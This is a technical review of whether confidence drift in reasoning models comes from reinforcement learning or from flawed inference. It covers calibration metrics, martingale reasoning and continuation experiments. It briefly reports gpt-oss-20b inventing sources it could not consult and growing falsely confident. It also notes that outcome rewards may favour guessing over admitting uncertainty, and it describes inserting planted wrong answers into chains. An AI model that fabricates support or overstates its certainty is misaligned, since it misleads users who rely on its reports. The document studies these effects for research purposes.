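# Whether drift in a reasoning model's confidence comes from reinforcement learning or from flawed inference

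## Confidence during a chain of thought, and two explanations of its drift

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long working text, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early and well-known examples. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the chain of thought affects the answer. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence at any point in the chain, and these estimates often move in a direction that was predictable before the chain began. Drift is this predictable movement, and it excludes ups and downs that cancel out on average.

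Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 sentences from reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and asked how much confidence the panel's experts had attached to each. They repeated this under different thinking budgets, which cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chain. The model overrated the experts' confidence by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with 384 tokens, and even with the largest budget its accuracy was about the same as with no thinking. The model was rating experts' confidence in climate statements, so these results bear only indirectly on a model's confidence in its own answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a more direct example, in which gpt-oss-20b, an open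 model from OpenAI, answers a factual question. Early in the chain the model wrote "maybe in 2005", and later "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but that answer was wrong.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, because the model invented details and then relied on them. The other kind of explanation is training, which could have taught the model to end up sounding sure regardless of what it had found.

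### Four ways to read confidence

Researchers have no instrument that reads a model's confidence directly. They use four procedures, which need not agree with one another.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model reports in words or numbers. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked their models for a number from 0 to 1 after each response. The method takes little compute and works on any model, but the number is generated text. As they point out, it may reflect the fluency of the preceding chain or habits from training as much as any internal estimate. The number is also often missing, and only 574 of their 1,368 responses could be scored. If a model hedges when unsure instead of giving a number, the responses left out would be those where its confidence was low.

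Researchers compute token confidence from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens it writes. They can use the probability of the answer token alone or average over the whole chain. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, average the negative log probabilities of the few most likely next tokens at each position, which gives a score that rises as the model concentrates on one candidate. With two candidates at 0.5 each, the score is 0.69; at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.20. This score measures certainty about the next word, and a model can be certain how a sentence will end while its answer is doubtful. A score from the answer token alone can miss uncertainty elsewhere in the chain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that uncertainty in reasoning models is spread along the chain. In four of seven comparisons there, stated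 confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer token did. Researchers have not settled whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated in general, and the literature review in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies supporting each.

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when an experimenter cuts off its chain of thought and requires an answer at once. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, forced an answer every 512 tokens by opening a side branch, closing the thinking there and asking for a boxed answer, while the main chain continued undisturbed. An experimenter can sample several forced answers at one point and use the share that agree as a measure of confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) instead reads the spread over candidate answers from the model's probabilities. On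 67% of the paper's forecasting questions, the model's answer without a chain was the one it usually reached with a chain.

An experimenter can measure agreement among forced answers without knowing the correct answer. An experimenter who does know it can also estimate two other quantities. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that an answer forced at a given point is correct. The final-correctness forecast is the probability, at the same point, that the model's final answer will be correct. Zhou and colleagues call these "commitment" and "verdict", respectively.

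The last procedure has a second model judge the text. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each step of a chain and score the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They chose this because they distrusted both stated and token confidence, and because a judge sees roughly what a human reader sees. On a small sample, two human evaluators' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the judge instead reads a partial chain and infers which option the model will choose, under instructions not to solve the question itself. The judge's instructions affect the quality of its scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found differences in quality between judges that scored identical chains under different instructions.

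### Scoring confidence against results

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, but not if only 60 are.

The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy. For example, if ten answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. Hiremath and Hiremath told Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-following model from Meta, to work through 47 trick questions at length. Its average stated confidence was about 0.984 and its accuracy was 0.739, a gap of 0.245.

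A gap of zero does not prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.6 confidence, all of them right, and five at 1.0, of which three are right. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.8, yet the model is underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 1.0. To detect such errors, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the sizes of the gaps in each bin. The result, called the expected calibration error, can never be smaller than the overall gap. Hiremath and Hiremath report an expected calibration error of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245, which cannot both be true of the same answers, so their calibration-error curve deserves less trust than their plain averages.

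The Brier score is the average squared difference between probability forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The score also penalises a failure to tell cases apart. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, while a model that gave 1 to its right answers and 0 to its wrong ones would score 0.

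### Why a coherent belief has no expected direction

All of these compare confidence with the truth. Another test needs no answer key, because it looks only at how a belief moves. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at step } t\,] = b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the probability that a reasoner gives at step $t$ to some fixed proposition, such as "the answer is 17". Coherent beliefs have this property because someone who puts 60% on the proposition now, but expects on average to put 80% on it after another page of work, already has grounds for 80% and should move there immediately.

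The belief can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose the reasoner at 60% is about to check the answer by substituting it back into the equation, and the check passes 90% of the time if 17 is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The check then has a 66% chance of passing, which would raise the belief to about 82% by Bayes' rule, and a 34% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 18%. The smaller, more likely gain and the larger, less likely loss balance, so the expected belief is still exactly 60%. Working something out counts as evidence here because the reasoner doesn't know the result beforehand.

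A single chain in which confidence climbs is not evidence of a flaw. The evidence has to come from many chains whose changes in confidence don't average out to zero. He et al. use a narrower version of the condition, under which the starting belief alone must not predict the change in belief. Zhou et al. prove that the final-correctness forecast is a martingale for any fixed way of continuing the chain, because an exact forecast already averages over every possible continuation. However, the proposition must stay fixed. "The answer I would give right now is correct" refers to a different answer whenever the model changes its answer, so some readouts may drift without anything being wrong.

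### How reasoning models are trained

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, it trains on examples of requests with good replies, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of replies human raters prefer. The result is an ordinary chat model. It will write a chain of thought if a user asks for one, but developers have not yet rewarded it for reaching correct answers through long chains.

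That reward comes in the next stage, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic checker gives 1 to each attempt with a correct final answer and 0 to the others. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the now dominant recipe to DeepSeek-R1. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced disorderly text in mixed languages, and that a preliminary round of supervised training on worked examples fixed this. The caller can cap the length of the finished model's thinking phase, but the cap controls it only loosely. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) counted the tokens its models actually used, because the requested budget was a poor guide.

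A widely used method for the reinforcement-learning stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the score, called the advantage, as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Take eight responses, four of them correct. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct response gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight is correct, that response gets about +2.65 and the seven others about −0.38 each. If all eight agree, there is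 nothing to compare and the group teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems.

The checker grades only the final answer, so a hesitant chain of thought and a confident one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. Every token in a response also receives the same advantage, so a phrase such as "let me double-check" becomes more or less likely along with the rest of the response, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

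### The two families of explanation

The training explanation is that models learn this drift during reinforcement learning. Training may favour longer chains, which give confidence more steps in which to change. It may preserve reflection phrases because they happened to occur in correct responses. Or the reward may favour settling on one answer. This last idea could build on the survey by Hu and colleagues, which covers several studies that found reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers a model produces.

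The inference account attributes the drift to a flaw in how the model handles uncertainty while it writes. Hiremath and Hiremath call one such mechanism hypothesis lock-in. The first few sentences of a chain lean toward some answer, and because the model conditions on them, later sentences are more likely to fit that answer than to contradict it. By the end the chain is long and consistent, and the model treats that consistency as evidence for the answer, although all of it follows from one initial guess. This explanation does not involve reward. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that it is an idealisation and that real models sometimes change answers halfway.

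The two explanations lead to different predictions for a model that never had reinforcement learning for reasoning. If reinforcement learning causes the drift, this model should show little or no drift when researchers use the same chain length and the same confidence readout. Drift should then appear during reinforcement learning and change when the reward changes. If flawed inference is the cause, the model's confidence should drift as soon as someone prompts it to reason at length. Reinforcement learning could make that drift larger or smaller but would not be needed to produce it.

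It is hard to find a model that reinforcement learning has not influenced. Most instruction-tuned models have been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Hiremath and Hiremath, whose main explanation is lock-in, add that human raters tend to prefer confident and coherent replies. Drift in an instruction-tuned model could therefore still come from an earlier stage of training. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, on which Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments, learned by imitating chains from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have copied habits that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. Both explanations could also be true, since training could amplify a flaw that was already there. A cleaner comparison starts from one model and varies only the later training. Li and colleagues did this with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training copies of it on the same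 problems by reinforcement learning, by imitation of a stronger model's correct solutions, and by distillation.

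## When rising confidence is what correct reasoning predicts

Even a reasoner that handled uncertainty perfectly would show some drift in confidence, so drift is not always an error. Suppose such a reasoner faces a question with two possible answers, A and B. It starts by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. By the end of its work it will give 0.9 to one of them and 0.1 to the other, but it can't know in advance which.

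The starting belief settles how often it ends on each answer. Let $p$ be the probability that it ends on A. Its final belief in A is then 0.9 with probability $p$ and 0.1 otherwise. A coherent belief has no expected direction, so these must average to the 0.6 it holds now:

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.625$$

Over 1,000 questions of this kind, the reasoner ends on A 625 times and on B 375 times. Its belief in A rises by 0.3 when it ends on A and falls by 0.5 when it ends on B. The total rise equals the total fall, so its average belief in A stays at 0.6.

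Two other readouts rise on the same questions. Top confidence, the probability of whichever answer is currently ahead, goes from 0.6 to 0.9 every time. Confidence in the answer the reasoner eventually chooses also rises, though a researcher can compute it only once the chain is finished. That answer starts with a probability of 0.6 in 625 cases and 0.4 in 375 cases, an average of 0.525, and ends at 0.9. On a graph, this rise looks like a model talking itself into an answer, even though the reasoning is correct.

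The reasoner's average belief in whichever answer is correct also rises, from 0.52 to 0.82 in the example. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) proves that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, each new observation raises belief in the true hypothesis on average. With two hypotheses, belief in the false one falls on average, but with three or more it can rise for a while, for instance when the false hypothesis resembles the true one and the early evidence fits both. So even when confidence in a particular wrong answer grows on average over questions with the same correct answer, the reasoning can be flawless.

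### Why top confidence rises on average

If $b$ is the reasoner's belief in A, its top confidence is the larger of $b$ and $1-b$. Plotted against $b$, this is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. A function with this shape is convex, which means that the average of its values at several points is never below its value at the average point. The reasoner's next belief may land on either side of its present one, but the average of those landing points is the present belief, so

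$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b_{t+1},\,1-b_{t+1})\big] \;\ge\; \max(b_t,\,1-b_t)$$

The same holds for any number of possible answers, because the largest of several numbers is also a convex function of them.

The inequality allows average top confidence to stay the same. Suppose the reasoner's next step would move its belief in A from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal chances. A leads or ties in both cases, so average top confidence stays at 0.6. It rises only if further reasoning might change which answer leads. In the main example, the reasoner switches to B in 37.5% of cases, and B then leads A by 0.8. The average rise is the product of these two numbers, 0.3.

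A perfect reasoner's average top confidence can rise only if the reasoner might change its answer. In premature confidence, forced answers match the final answer from near the start, so correct reasoning can explain little of any later rise in top confidence.

### Comparing the rise with accuracy

The reasoner's extra confidence in the example is justified. If it had to answer at the start, it would choose A and be right 60% of the time. At the end, it is right 90% of the time. Top confidence and accuracy both rise by 0.3, and the overconfidence gap is zero at both points.

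A researcher can therefore test a real model by measuring its confidence and accuracy on the same questions at several points. Convexity can explain a rise in confidence that accuracy matches, but not any excess. The initial gap between confidence and accuracy also matters, because a model that starts with 0.5 confidence and 0.7 accuracy and ends with 0.9 for both has gained twice as much confidence as accuracy, but only by correcting its underconfidence.

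The results from Lacombe and colleagues fail this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings exceeded the climate experts' by more as its thinking budget grew. On a second set of expert judgements, from the cancer research agency IARC, the excess rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens of thinking. A perfect reasoner's ratings would have matched the experts' on average at every budget, however confident it became.

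Selecting questions by outcome makes the comparison misleading. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort, and finds that calibration error on them grows with effort. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces the models' mistaken thinking. That may be true, but the perfect reasoner would produce the same pattern. In about 62 of its 1,000 questions, it begins with A, ends with A and is wrong. On those questions its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while its accuracy stays at zero, so its calibration error grows by 0.3. Its confidence is correct over all 1,000 questions, but the selection excludes the rest.

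Another test needs no answer key. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no proposition as $b(1-b)$ and movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. They prove that for a Bayesian the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.15. The squared changes are 0.09 in 62.5% of cases and 0.25 in 37.5%, which also average 0.15. A model that climbs from 0.6 to 0.9 on A for every question, in ten steps of 0.03, also reduces its uncertainty by 0.15, but its total movement is only 0.009 because every step is small and in the same direction.

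In Augenblick and Rabin's model of biased updating, strong confirmation bias produces this pattern of too little movement for the certainty gained. The test needs many chains, because a Bayesian may meet no surprises in a single chain. It also needs a fairly clean readout, because noise adds movement that isn't in the model's beliefs, and enough of it could hide a real shortage. For example, a reading that is too high by chance makes the next one look like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that the same random error enters two consecutive changes with opposite signs.

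### Two probabilities of being right

The discussion so far concerns what a reasoner believes. Zhou and colleagues ask a related question about how a chain of thought affects the answer. They compare stop-now accuracy (the chance that an answer forced now is correct) with the final-correctness forecast (the chance that the final answer will be correct). For the perfect reasoner, stop-now accuracy starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.9. The forecast is 0.9 from the start, since the final answer will be right 90% of the time, whichever answer it turns out to be.

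An example shows why the forecast is a martingale. If 50 of 100 possible continuations of a chain end correctly, the forecast is 50%. The model then writes another paragraph. In 40 of the continuations that paragraph is promising and 30 of them succeed, so the new forecast is 75%. In the other 60 only 20 succeed, so the new forecast is 33%. Weighted by how often each happens, the new forecasts average 50%. This also holds for a chain that is about to ruin a good answer, because the original 50% already counts the continuations in which that happens.

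Stop-now accuracy has no such guarantee, because it ignores what would happen later. The two probabilities must meet at the end of the chain, where the current answer is the final answer. Since the forecast has no expected change, any gap between them has to close through changes in stop-now accuracy. Writing $\pi_t$ for stop-now accuracy, $\Phi_t$ for the forecast and $d_s$ for the expected change in stop-now accuracy at step $s$:

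$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} d_s \;\Big|\; \text{everything known at step } t\Big]$$

The gap equals the remaining drift with its sign reversed. For the perfect reasoner, the gap starts at 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so stop-now accuracy rises by 0.3.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of two chains, each with a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the model had to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second. Continuing would lower its accuracy by 25 points on average in the first chain, so it should stop there, and raise it by 25 points on average in the second, so it should continue. The forecast can stay at 50% in both chains until the last step. Some developers train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether a chain will end correctly. The result means that developers could not use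 even a perfect probe of this kind to decide when the model should stop.

A forecast made from incomplete information can drift even when it is calibrated. In another of their examples, a fair coin decides whether the chain will end correctly, and an early signal in the chain matches the coin 80% of the time. A forecast that uses the signal gives 0.8 or 0.2. If the next forecast uses only the latest text, where the signal no longer appears, it gives 0.5. Each forecast is calibrated, yet anyone who saw the 0.8 could predict the fall of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues found that changes in their own probes' readings were also predictable. On a scale of predictability where an exact forecast would score zero, the probes for final correctness scored about 0.25 in both models they tested, close to the 0.28 and 0.22 of the probes for stop-now accuracy. They could not tell whether the cause was forgotten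 information or estimation error, and their main findings rest on graded answers instead of probe readings.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the martingale standard for beliefs that change with new information. It is disputed whether the standard also applies to a reasoner with limited time to compute, which might foresee a change in its beliefs before doing the reasoning that justifies the change. The result about the forecast does not depend on that dispute.

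### How often continuing loses a correct answer

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues went back to the chains of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They marked the first point where each chain gave a correct forced answer, provided this happened within its first 2,048 tokens. This gave 379 points, chosen without looking at how any chain ended. From each point they sampled four new continuations with the remaining token budget. Since every forced answer was correct at these points, any drop in accuracy came from continuing.

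The average loss was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and all four lost it at only three. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. If the researchers had studied only chains that ended wrong, they would have estimated the average loss from continuing at about 52 percentage points.

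Because every case began with a correct answer, the 3.6 points measure only the harm. In a separate sample of 2,936 chains, eight for each of 367 harder problems, 100 had a correct answer early and finished wrong, while 249 had no correct answer early and finished right.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a perfect stopping rule could gain by using the answer key to stop each chain at the best place. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model, while the rule saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical stopping rules they replayed improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping early in these models mostly saves computation.

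They then tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the points they inserted a sentence, written as if the model had just rechecked its work, that stated a wrong answer. Where possible they used the model's most common wrong answer to that problem in other runs. When the model had to answer right after the insertion, it was correct in only 32.2% of cases and repeated the planted answer in 64.4%. When it was free to keep reasoning, 93.6% of its continuations ended correctly, almost the same as the 94.4% without the insertion, and only 5.0% ended on the planted answer.

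So the accuracy of forced answers can fall by more than 60 points and recover, and an experimenter who read only those answers would infer a collapse in the model's reasoning when almost none occurred. A vaguer insertion, stating that the answer was wrong without naming an alternative, had little effect, and 91.7% of forced answers stayed correct. Forced answers seem to copy whatever value the chain last asserted. The experiment is also weak evidence against the simplest version of hypothesis lock-in, in which whatever the chain asserts decides what follows. The evidence is weak because the work that had led to the correct answer was still in the chain for the model to use.

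### Why accuracy falls among unfinished chains

Several researchers have found that more thinking eventually makes answers worse. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that accuracy improves at first and then declines, and attributes the decline to overthinking. Many graphs of this kind show, at each length, the average over the chains still running, and that group changes as chains finish.

If four chains are running and three currently hold a correct answer, accuracy is 75%. When two of the correct chains finish, one of the remaining two is correct, so accuracy among running chains drops to 50% even though no chain changed its answer. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the later averages contain more hard problems.

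Zhou and colleagues split the change in such an average into two parts that sum to it exactly. The first is the change within chains, which compares the same chains at two lengths and counts only those still running at the later one. The second is the effect of some chains ending, which is the average at the earlier length over the chains that reach the later length, minus the average over all chains running at the earlier length. They added up these changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for six models from three families, on the harder MATH-500 problems.

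| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Change within chains | Change in which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In five models, but not in Qwen3.5 2B, accuracy among the chains still running falls as other chains finish and leave the group, even though the remaining chains improve. The 1.5B model shows the same split on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, with a gain of 7.3 percentage points within chains and a loss of 11.7 from the changing group. When its chains could run to 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain within chains was 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to 21.8, so the evidence for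 improvement at that length is weak.

A gain within chains is a net figure, so it can hide losses. In the 1.5B model's original run, 40 of 367 chains went from a correct forced answer to a wrong one at some point, though most recovered before the end. The split is also uninformative about experiments that extend every chain past its natural end, for example by adding "Wait", because the group of chains does not change.

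Plotting average confidence against chain length can mislead in the same way. Suppose five chains have a confidence of 0.9 and five have 0.6. The more confident five answer and stop, and the others rise to 0.7. The average among running chains has fallen from 0.75 to 0.7, although no chain became less confident. A study of drift therefore has to follow the same chains throughout.

### How far the findings extend

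Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only mathematics and open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Even within mathematics, the hardest problems are mostly untested. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, only 12 of the 1.5B model's 120 chains reached a correct answer early. None of the 12 later lost it, but with so few chains, the true rate of losing a correct answer could still be as high as about 25%.

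The forcing procedure also matters. When the researchers cut off 160 chains and closed the thinking phase without asking for a boxed answer, 69% gave no answer within the allowed space. When the model did answer, its answer and the forced one were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. Stop-now accuracy therefore measures how the model answers when interrupted in a particular way, and the model might have answered differently if it had chosen to stop there.

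The losses may be larger outside mathematics. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut chains at many points, sampled 16 answers at each, and compared accuracy at the end with accuracy at the best point. Across six models, the average loss was 1.83 points on MATH-500, 12.42 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and 16.98 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 7B model that Zhou and colleagues used lost 2.82 points on MATH-500 and 25.64 on GPQA.

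These losses are not comparable with the 3.6 points, because Guan and colleagues choose the best point in hindsight. Their measure can never show a gain, and chance variation in the sampled answers inflates it. If a chain's true accuracy were 50% throughout, and 16 answers were sampled at each of 30 or so points, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 75%. The chain would seem to have lost 25 points when it had lost none. Chance variation is much smaller when accuracy is close to 100%, which may explain part of the contrast between mathematics and science questions. The contrast is still a reason not to assume that losses are as small elsewhere as they are in mathematics.

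### Which readouts can reveal a failure

For each readout, a researcher has to find that the model departs from what a perfect reasoner would produce before blaming the drift on either reinforcement learning or flawed inference.

| Readout | Perfect reasoner in the example | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the answer that led at the start | Stays at 0.6 on average | An average rise or fall over many chains |
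| Top confidence | Rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | A growing excess over accuracy |
| Confidence in the eventual answer | Rises from 0.525 to 0.9 | None from the rise alone |
| Top confidence on questions answered wrongly throughout | Rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | None from the rise alone |
| Stop-now accuracy | Rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | A fall within the same chains |
| Exact final-correctness forecast | Stays at 0.9 | None, since it has no expected direction even when continuing does harm |

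Belief in the answer that led at the start is the most useful of these for studying confidence when no answer key exists, because the proposition stays fixed. The regression test of He and colleagues also needs this kind of belief. A departure from the baseline shows that something is wrong but not where. If a model starts with 0.8 confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time and then reasons well, its average confidence in them will fall. That downward drift comes from an error made before the chain of reasoning began, which the chain is correcting.

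Stop-now accuracy measures whether answers get worse, so it can't detect unjustified confidence in answers that stay the same. Zhou and colleagues graded answers without asking the models how sure they were. The models could have kept every correct answer and still become far too confident in the wrong ones.

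## How a model's own text can make it overconfident

A model can become overconfident, even without reward encouraging it, if it counts its own text as evidence. Suppose its first guess at a problem is 17, with a 60% chance of being right, and it writes "the answer is probably 17". As in hypothesis lock-in, it is now more likely to write a paragraph supporting 17 than one against it. After three such paragraphs, it judges how confident it is. Those paragraphs are part of its input, and nothing marks them as results of the first guess, so it may count them as new evidence and become more than 60% confident.

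Bayes' rule shows how far this can push confidence. The odds on 17 start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if 17 is right divided by the probability of seeing it if 17 is wrong. If the model treats each paragraph as evidence with a ratio of 1.5, the final odds are

$$1.5 \times 1.5^3 \approx 5.06$$

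which is a confidence of 5.06/6.06, or 0.835. But the model would have written the paragraphs just as readily if 17 had been wrong, because the guess produced them. Their true ratio is 1, so the odds should have stayed at 1.5. Over 1,000 such problems the model is right 600 times and reports 0.835 every time, an overconfidence gap of 0.235.

A chain of thought can also contain real evidence. The ratio of 1.5 would be correct for an argument that the model manages to construct 90% of the time when its answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. But the model can still count that evidence more than once. If the first paragraph makes such an argument and the other two only restate it, the correct confidence is 0.69, but the model still reports 0.835.

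Repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct, even when a model answers the same question several times from scratch. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares confidence measures for two model families on trivia questions. It finds that agreement between repeated samples is a poor substitute for the confidence the model states with its answer, because separate samples often repeat the same error. Paragraphs within one chain of reasoning are even less independent, since the model reads the earlier ones as it writes each new one.

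### The lock-in model and its test

Hiremath and Hiremath give this idea a formal version. A language model first draws a hypothesis $h_0$ from the answers it finds plausible. It then writes the chain one token at a time, drawing each token given the question, $h_0$ and the text so far. At the end it gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the whole chain. Confidence depends on a consistency score, the share of tokens that support the first hypothesis:

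$$C_t = \frac{\text{number of the first } t \text{ tokens that support } h_0}{t}$$

Hiremath and Hiremath assume that confidence never falls when this score rises, and that each new token is at least as likely to support $h_0$ as the one before it. They also assume that nothing in the chain changes $h_0$, so the answer is right exactly when the first guess was. Under these assumptions, a longer chain can raise confidence but not accuracy, so the overconfidence gap widens.

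The score is the share of tokens that support the guess, so length alone does not raise it. If 70% of the tokens support the guess throughout, the score is 0.7 after 100 tokens and 0.7 after 1,000. Confidence rises only if that share grows as the text goes on. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that it does, but their appendix also sets the expected share equal to a constant, which would give no drift.

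The assumption that the first guess never changes fits their own experiment badly. They varied the amount of reasoning by instruction, from answering directly to working through several approaches and checking the result. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they tested at more than one level, rose from 0.461 to 0.739 accuracy. Its average stated confidence was already 0.954 with no reasoning, so it had little room to rise. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore halved, from 0.493 to 0.245, whereas the lock-in model predicts that it will grow. They also predicted that calibration error would fall at first and then rise. The error they report rises after the first level and is lowest with the most reasoning, but those figures conflict with their averages. They estimate that they had only 40 to 50 usable answers per level.

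They count persistent errors as support for lock-in. In one case the model accepted an invalid syllogism with a confidence of 1.0, both when it answered directly and after brief reasoning. But the model could not see its first response when it wrote the second. The repeated error shows that the model tends to get this question wrong, which could happen without any influence from earlier text.

### Invented support in gpt-oss-20b

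Actual chains of thought are a better place to look for the mechanism. In the chain where gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", the question was about recognition from AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. Between the two statements, the model wrote that it could check the person's CV and referred to a list of fellows on the society's website, but it had access to neither. With less reasoning effort on the same question, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer.

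One chain can't show how common this is, so *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* also measures where wrong final answers first appear. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions require several linked facts, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The chain then repeated the wrong answer, more often when the chain was longer, and often added fabricated details.

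These positions are fractions of each chain's length, and the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. The 17.2% point in a high-effort chain is therefore roughly three times as many tokens from the start as the 45.7% point in the short one. The model may well have taken longer to reach its wrong answer at high effort, but it wrote most of the chain with that answer already in its context, leaving many tokens over which the mechanism could operate.

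A model's decision whether to answer is better evidence of unjustified confidence. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". At higher reasoning effort, its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25%, but its accuracy did not improve consistently across the three question sets. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined at lower effort. A calibrated reasoner would also answer more questions as it became sure of more of them, but most of its new answers would be right.

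More reasoning could also have made the model less cautious without making it more confident. The outcome reward described earlier gives an honest "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training may favour guessing. But longer chains don't always make a model less cautious. Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared became refusals, so the extra text seems to have made the model less certain.

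Factual recall is also an extreme case. Nobody can derive a stranger's birthday by reasoning, and the researchers prove that a fixed model can't gain information about the answers to such questions by thinking longer. It may recall something it failed to recall at first, but any other support it writes for its guess has a true likelihood ratio of 1, like the three paragraphs in the example.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

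Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, offer a more direct view of confidence along the chain of thought. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. They then cut off each chain at every token, added the marker that opens the answer, and computed the probability that the model would now write the answer it eventually gave. From this they subtracted the probability of that answer with no reasoning. The average increase followed nearly the same rising curve for chains that ended in right answers and chains that ended in wrong ones.

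The perfect reasoner from the previous section produces the same curves, so they don't by themselves show that a model becomes overconfident in whatever it writes. The perfect reasoner is right 90% of the time whether it ends on A or on B, so its right and wrong answers contain the same mix of As and Bs. Its confidence in the eventual answer therefore grows equally in both groups.

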